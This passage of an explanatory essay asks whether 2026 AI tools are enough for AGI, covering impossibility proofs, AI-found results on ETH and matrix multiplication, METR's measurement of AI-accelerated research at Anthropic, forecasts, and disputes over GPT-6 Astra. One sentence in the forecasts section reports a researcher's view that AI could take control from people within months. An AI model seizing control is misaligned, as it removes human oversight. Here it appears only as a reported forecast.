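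Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. How serious this is depends on the change. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and a system scores 95.05%. If one task in a thousand is replaced by one it always fails, its score drops to about 94.96% and it no longer qualifies, though it is almost as capable as before. This problem comes from having a pass mark. A system that fails most tasks after each is slightly reworded is more worrying, because it really is brittle.

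Majumdar's last result is that no computer program can examine every possible system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. For any program $X$, one can build a system that first runs $X$ and then, if $X$ stops, behaves as an AGI. This system is an AGI only if $X$ stops, so a program that always decided correctly could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Majumdar concludes that a system cannot reliably certify its own generality either, and that plans for AI to improve itself are badly posed if they depend on such a certificate.

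That is not a serious obstacle, because nobody needs a perfect examiner. An examiner can set a time limit, draw a thousand tasks at random from an agreed distribution, and estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points. Universities award medical degrees on weaker evidence, without proof that the new doctor will cope with every patient. Majumdar's results do not rule out any of the three toolboxes, because they limit what people can know about a system, not what they can build.

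## Whether AI can supply the missing tools

None of those mathematical arguments rules out an AGI program that nobody has thought of yet. Even if the sceptics are right that writing one takes an idea computer science does not have, today's AI might find that idea, or help people find it much sooner than they would alone. In that case, current tools would only need to be enough to build AI that can discover what is missing. Sceptics often assume instead that people will have to find the idea themselves, which could take decades.

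The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's machine was already more than an AGI, while people now start the argument from a machine that need only be good at computer science research and may be bad at a lot else.

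If the argument works, a sceptic could be right about the tools and still badly wrong about the date.

### What the argument assumes

AI can supply the missing idea only if that idea exists and can be found. Penrose would deny that it exists, and Landgrebe and Smith would deny that anyone could find it, but none of them has proved their claim.

To supply a missing ability, machines built with today's tools must also be able to do the research without that ability. Human researchers develop judgement over years of failed experiments, and a model that cannot learn lastingly from experience may never develop it. Such a model might need continual learning to discover how to build it. The proofs of 2026 suggest that models can do a lot with notes and a large context, but the Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, whereas a research programme can take a decade.

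An AI with a promising idea about learning also needs computer chips, data and time to test it, and more intelligence does not automatically provide them.

Finally, the search has to succeed before new discoveries become too hard to make, and somebody has to recognise the right idea. The standard method of training neural networks became popular in 1986, but these networks did not clearly beat other methods at recognising objects in photographs until 2012, when researchers had enough data and computing power. An AI that dropped every idea with poor early results would have rejected this training method.

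### A party, 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The results of autumn 2026 are good evidence that AI can make discoveries in computer science. One concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem mentioned earlier. Suppose a party host has a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". A guest list meets a condition if it satisfies at least one part. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any guest list meets all the conditions.

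With $n$ possible guests there are $2^n$ lists, so checking them all takes about $10^{30}$ steps for 100 guests. Researchers had found faster algorithms that take roughly $1.31^n$ steps, or about 500 billion for 100 guests. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, implied that such improvements have a limit, because for some fixed number $c>0$ every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

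In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that breaks every such limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as roughly

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction that multiplies $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation by an internal Claude model, whose algorithm also counts solutions. Both companies have versions in Lean. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes another from a month later. People could therefore understand and improve on the idea once they had it.

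Most specialists had believed ETH, though with little direct evidence. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believe such conjectures. His first reason for each was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, which he admitted was "not mathematical evidence". Specialists had concluded that no faster algorithm existed because nobody knew how to find one.

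Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. For example, ETH implied that there is essentially no shortcut for finding a group of $k$ people who all know each other in a large crowd. That may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it. The same applies to any claim based on ETH that learning human behaviour would take astronomical resources.

The new algorithm does not solve every problem in NP faster. Fortnow notes that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

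### Multiplying matrices

The other result concerns multiplying matrices, which here are square grids of numbers. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, which takes $n$ multiplications when the matrices have $n$ rows. The product has $n^2$ entries, so the ordinary method takes about $n^3$ multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller matrices, each of which can be divided the same way. Saving one multiplication in eight at every level reduces the total for $n$-by-$n$ matrices from about $n^3$ to about $n^{2.81}$. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because any method has to write down $n^2$ answers, and many expected that 2 was the limit.

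*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October and, on 24 November, a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. The table ignores constant factors.

| Exponent | Source | Operations for 10,000 rows | Operations for a million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ordinary method | 1 trillion | $10^{18}$ |
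| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion | $7\times10^{16}$ |
| 2.371 | Best by 2024 | 3 billion | $1.7\times10^{14}$ |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 1 billion | $3.2\times10^{13}$ |
| 2 | What many expected | 100 million | $10^{12}$ |

Several mathematicians have since derived the faster method in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote it out as an explicit algorithm. The November proof is more surprising, because it has to rule out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has invented. The best earlier proofs of this kind showed only that the work must exceed a fixed multiple of $n^2$, such as $2.5n^2$. OpenAI's proof shows that if some method had an exponent below 9/4, using it repeatedly could shrink certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, below their proven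 minimum size. It follows that multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions.

Both answers contradicted what most experts expected. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered that ETH was true and the exponent was 2.

### Why no program got faster

Theorems like these describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and the inputs people care about may be far too small for the advantage to appear. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out when OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm does something other than try every possibility. Even its best version does so only when the variables and clauses number at least $2^{131071}$, whereas the observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms.

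For matrices, the difficulty is the constant factor that the table leaves out. If the new method took a million times $n^{2.25}$ operations, it would overtake the ordinary method only when

$$10^6\,n^{2.25}=n^3,$$

that is, at $n=10^8$. A matrix with that many rows has $10^{16}$ entries and fills 40 petabytes at four bytes each. The million is only an illustration, but researchers had already found that the methods behind 2.371 were useless in practice. Real programs also spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of memory, which the theorem doesn't count.

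Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so a faster way to multiply matrices would speed up AI directly. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces for Google's chips. The change made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

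### How AI research has been improving

In AI research, algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises an estimate of its pace by Anson Ho and colleagues, who put models that had taken different tests on one scale and compared their scores with the computation used to train them. They found that each year, companies need about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same ability. At that rate, a training run that took 600 days would take about 100 days on the same chips a year later, and about 17 the year after.

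Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, but finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It looks at the model trained with the least computing power to reach each level of ability. This favours companies that are catching up, which can copy the leaders' methods and train on their models' answers.

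Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. If their guesses have become more exaggerated over time, the sixfold estimate is too low, because it attributes to computation some gains that came from better methods.

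These figures measure better settings for old methods and entirely new methods in the same units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates the two. One enormous gain came in 2017 and 2018, when the transformer replaced an older design that read text one word at a time. Another came in 2022, when DeepMind corrected the advice of a 2020 study, led by Kaplan, to spend extra computation mainly on bigger networks. DeepMind found that this left networks with too little text to learn from. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, beat a model with 280 billion that had used about as much computation, because Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text.

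Most people would call the transformer a new idea, whereas Chinchilla was a better choice of model size and amount of training data. If AI makes only improvements like Chinchilla, they will lead to AGI only if current tools are already enough. Such improvements would still help the search for a new idea indirectly, by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

### The pace at Anthropic

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI performs, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to follow the process. But having AI write most of the code may not make a laboratory's research much faster if the slow part is waiting for results.

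METR therefore tried to measure the effect on progress by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It used an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests, most of which have definite goals and answers that can be checked. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 in the year after, or 1.9 times as fast. Other assumptions about how difficult the tests are gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one.

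METR had far better access than other outsiders, but its readers have to trust much of what it reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but points out that Anthropic's public models alone could instead fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace.

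A jump may also have less dramatic explanations. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors or have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. METR concluded that growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the details. Progress had also nearly doubled before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that earlier acceleration to April 2024, around the time people developed the first reasoning models. A doubling alone therefore does not show that AI did the research.

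Assuming METR is right, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's abilities depend on both its training computation and the quality of its algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

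$$\text{speed of discovery}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{computation for experiments}}.$$

Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computation then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and later ones take more work.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12, but people are poor judges of this. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. (The tools of 2026 are much better, but self-assessment may not be.)

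### What faster thinking cannot speed up

By Cotra's formula, if AI supplied a hundred times as much labour but the computation for experiments stayed the same, discoveries would come only ten times as fast. The limit could be tighter in practice, because some experiments can't be done at small scale. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale, so small trials would have understated it. If the missing idea works only in very large models, even a million AI researchers might have to wait for the same few training runs.

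Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how large an improvement each round produces in the next. If each improvement led to another 80% as large, all the rounds together would total only five times the first. Progress would keep speeding up if each improvement were instead 20% larger than the last, until something else ran short. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computation. The findings do not test his own, more moderate view that a shortage of computation could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

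Experiments can also be slow for reasons that more chips won't fix. A company that wanted to know whether an assistant still learns after six months in an office would have to wait six months, or invent a shorter test and hope that it measures the same thing. Experiments with kitchen robots also run in real time. METR's index consists mostly of tests that a program can mark, so it could rise twice as fast while work on these problems hardly speeds up. Even research skills "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of a later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

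Choosing a research direction may be even harder to automate. For 27 years people had asked whether ETH was true, and for more than 50 they had asked how fast matrices can be multiplied. They knew what an answer to either question would look like. Nobody can pose such a clear question about the missing idea behind general intelligence. LeCun thinks models should predict something other than words, Sutton wants agents that never stop learning, and Park wants an artificial hippocampus. An AI could not use any existing test to choose among these directions.

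If AI made research labour ten times as plentiful, a laboratory could pursue all three proposals, along with others that no human researcher would risk a career on. Early results would then partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue. This is more plausible if small experiments can show that an idea is good than if it takes a training run that costs billions of dollars. The argument that AI will supply the missing tools therefore depends heavily on how much it costs to identify the right one.

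### Forecasts after METR's findings

In February 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought progress was running behind their scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress on measurable questions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that AI was speeding up software research less than predicted.

By 10 November they had reversed this judgement, mostly because of METR. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was now five months ahead of the scenario. Their 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. It is for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now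 give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their simpler methods extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their more elaborate model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, which gave a date of February 2027. That is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the model's forecasts deserve less confidence after it gave the speed-up such a low probability.

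*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveys other reactions. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who named prosaic AGI in a 2016 essay, now thinks AI could take control from people within six to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Davidson expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks the evidence on whether progress will then keep accelerating "could still go either way".

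These people did not reach their new forecasts independently, because most were responding to the same partly redacted findings. They also changed their minds more about the speed of progress than about whether anything is missing. Most of the forecasts that give a date extend a trend to the point where AI can replace human researchers. If AI lacks an ability that the tests don't measure, the scores could pass that point while the companies still needed human researchers, which the companies would notice because they would still be hiring them.

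## The claims of September 2026 that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left others to decide whether Astra qualified.

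On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

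If Brockman and Huang are right, the tools of September 2026 are enough for AGI, because OpenAI has already built one with them. Outsiders still could not tell whether building it took a new idea, because OpenAI does not discuss Astra's design. The two men's financial interests are a reason to check the claim, but not evidence that it is false. The claim is hard to check because, as AGI Society points out, neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web does attribute a definition to Brockman, OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase doesn't specify which tasks count or how to score them.

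Huang had also declared AGI achieved in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman had suggested an unusual test: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang thought it could, though he did not think an AI could run Nvidia, according to TechSpot.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also said that as long as a model learns and adapts, it is a detail whether it keeps its memories in its weights or in written notes. That is reasonable, but the systems in the 2026 tests of learning on the job, which did not include Astra, mostly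 did badly whichever method they used.

### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which supports a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Walsh, an expert interviewed by the Australian Computer Society, doubts that anyone will find a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, which it nearly completed when it could keep its reasoning between moves. For two older tests, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The other is the Lovelace test,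 in which a machine must create something that its designers can't account for. This test may be too easy for a neural network, since its designers can't fully account for most of what it does.

Other proposals on the society's list need more than a conversation:

- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested asking a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.
- Ben Goertzel suggested having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree as a student would.
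- The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested seeing whether machines could do the jobs people are paid for.

The coffee test needs a robot, so Astra cannot take it alone. Someone who thinks AGI need only do intellectual work can set that test aside, though Yann LeCun would object. Nilsson's test is harder to set aside, because OpenAI's Charter also defines AGI by the work it can do. The society notes that several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence have never been directly tested on Astra.

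The society also lists scores that OpenAI published. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, all of which test agents. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools.

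These percentages don't measure distance from AGI. A score is weak evidence about human-level ability unless people have taken the same test under the same conditions. Probably no individual could score 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, because it covers so many specialities, but a competent clerk might score well above 41% on a test of routine office work.

### Several systems are not one

Two days after Huang's post, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only translated it into Lean. The announcement could easily be taken as further evidence for Huang's claim, but AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of several systems.

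The warning follows from what "general" means. Waymo's software drives cars and AlphaProof solves math olympiad problems, but the two together could not learn bookkeeping. A general system has to cope with jobs that nobody planned for, including ones that combine two skills in a new way, which a collection of specialists cannot do.

A company could answer that its main model can call on the others through a harness. That would be a good answer if somebody tested the combination as a single system, including on tasks where the main model has to work out which of the others it needs.

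The distinction matters less for the question of whether existing tools are enough. OpenAI built both models, and even if neither is general, its methods can evidently produce the abilities the two have shown. Nobody knows whether combining those abilities in one system, and adding the missing ones, will take more engineering or a new idea.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from his bet of 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agree that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G"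 in AGI. They group the tasks by who could be expected to do them.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything or spoiling it; answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies; write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, with no made-up facts; learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
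| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries that change a field; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Using a separate system for each task would not count, though developers may adapt a system to a task within reason. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on advances in robots. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000.

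Only six tasks belong to the first two groups, so a system that passes must also do at least two of the last four. Almost nobody could do that, and perhaps no one could do eight of the ten. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and a reader had already made the same point under the original post. Writing bug-free code is also demanding. If bugs occur independently, a programmer who wants a 90% chance of finishing 10,000 lines without one must average no more than about one bug per 95,000 lines, which is far better than ordinary commercial software.

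The test therefore works the opposite way from ARC-AGI. A system that passed would be at least as versatile as any person, but a system could be as general as most people and still fail.

In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In his response to Astra's release, he wrote that to his knowledge no AI had yet succeeded at any of the tasks. gleem quotes this response on a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

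That count may be harsh. Under the rules, a task can count if it is technically feasible with about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has attempted it. AI has come closest on the mathematical task, with Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes proof both now in Lean. But Marcus and Brundage later specified that a system must succeed with all 20 papers in a set from different areas of mathematics, and a few famous successes don't show that it would.

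Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence on the video-game task, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis arguably counts as a field-changing discovery, though people had posed the question long before. The books and screenplays are the hardest to assess, because the judges would have to agree on what deserves a prize.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of changing the subject, because Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* but then answered Huang with the ten tasks. The bet on those tasks is ten months older than the paper, so Marcus did not invent a stricter test to exclude Astra. He does have two standards, though, and the same system could meet one and fail the other.

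### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Several of the ten tasks require reliability, and most published scores are little evidence of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Google, measured reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the system must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

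The questions come in 136 groups of four, which differ in details such as names, colours or layout but need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. For a question that a model got right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

Kelly and colleagues multiply this number across the four questions in a group, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a group gets only a third of the credit, because its value is 1 for three questions and $5/15$ for the fourth.

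On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to get all 16 right, their average fell to 85.8%.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |

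If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would be right 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the lost credit came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right only on some tries.

Within a group of four questions, most of the leading models' failures involved just one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong but rarely missed the other three. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can normally count them in a similar one. An employer can't assume the same of a model, so it is hard to know which of its answers need checking.

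Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the mistakes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Longer reasoning helped a lot with puzzles and mathematics but makes little difference on visual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions when it reasoned at length instead of briefly, but only 3.1 points on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short questions about pictures, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

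In 8% of wrong answers, models responded to a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, another error that Chollet would recognise. For example, they gave the standard solution to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition.

These results do not show that the models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so models should make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. Four people each tried one question from every group, and 90.8% of their answers were right, below the best models' scores on a single try. If people's mistakes were independent too, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, and nobody asked the volunteers to repeat the questions, so the study can't compare how consistently people and models answer, which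 is the comparison that matters most for AGI.

The study shows that the leading models usually have the ability but sometimes fail to use it, since they got at least one answer right in nearly every group. It also gives some reason to expect ordinary development to help. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months after GPT-6 Astra, scored 16 points higher on vision. OpenAI has not explained the gain, but no one has suggested that it required a new theory of perception.

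### How the verdict depends on the definition

The evidence up to December 2026 supports different answers for different definitions.

| Standard for AGI | Do the leading models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Breadth alone, as Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser | Yes, since the first large language models |
| Forrester's "competent" stage | Yes, but barely |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as people | On simple games, but not shown for skills in general |
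| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not without lasting memory, which is worth ten of the 100 points |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not by Marcus's count |

Forrester's verdict sounds closest to Huang's, but the system it calls "competent" only has to work within one domain under close supervision. The firm credits Astra with building its own tools during the ARC games, but finds that Astra's learning "dies with the run". It also finds that today's models don't adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context a colleague would have. A manager who heard that AGI had arrived would probably expect these abilities.

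Early in 2026, before Astra, Todd listed things AI did worse than almost anyone, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Astra may have improved on some of these, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test any of them. Todd also suspects that a model could score 100 on the ten abilities and still fall short, because some abilities are hard to test.

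Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because AGI only has to match people, and a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would easily qualify. The objection about creativity is more relevant, but the autumn's results in mathematics and computer science, most of which came after he spoke, make it harder to defend without saying what kind of creativity is missing.

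Todd has a practical objection to announcing AGI early. If people hear that AGI is already here but their lives have hardly changed, they may conclude that it was never a big deal and be unprepared for a system that really could do almost any job. He would rather ask whether AI can automate a particular kind of work, such as programming, AI research or most jobs done remotely.

Prominent forecasters have continued to treat AGI as a future development. Demis Hassabis was still predicting its arrival in October. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated when AI could automate all white-collar work, which implies that they did not think Astra could already do it.
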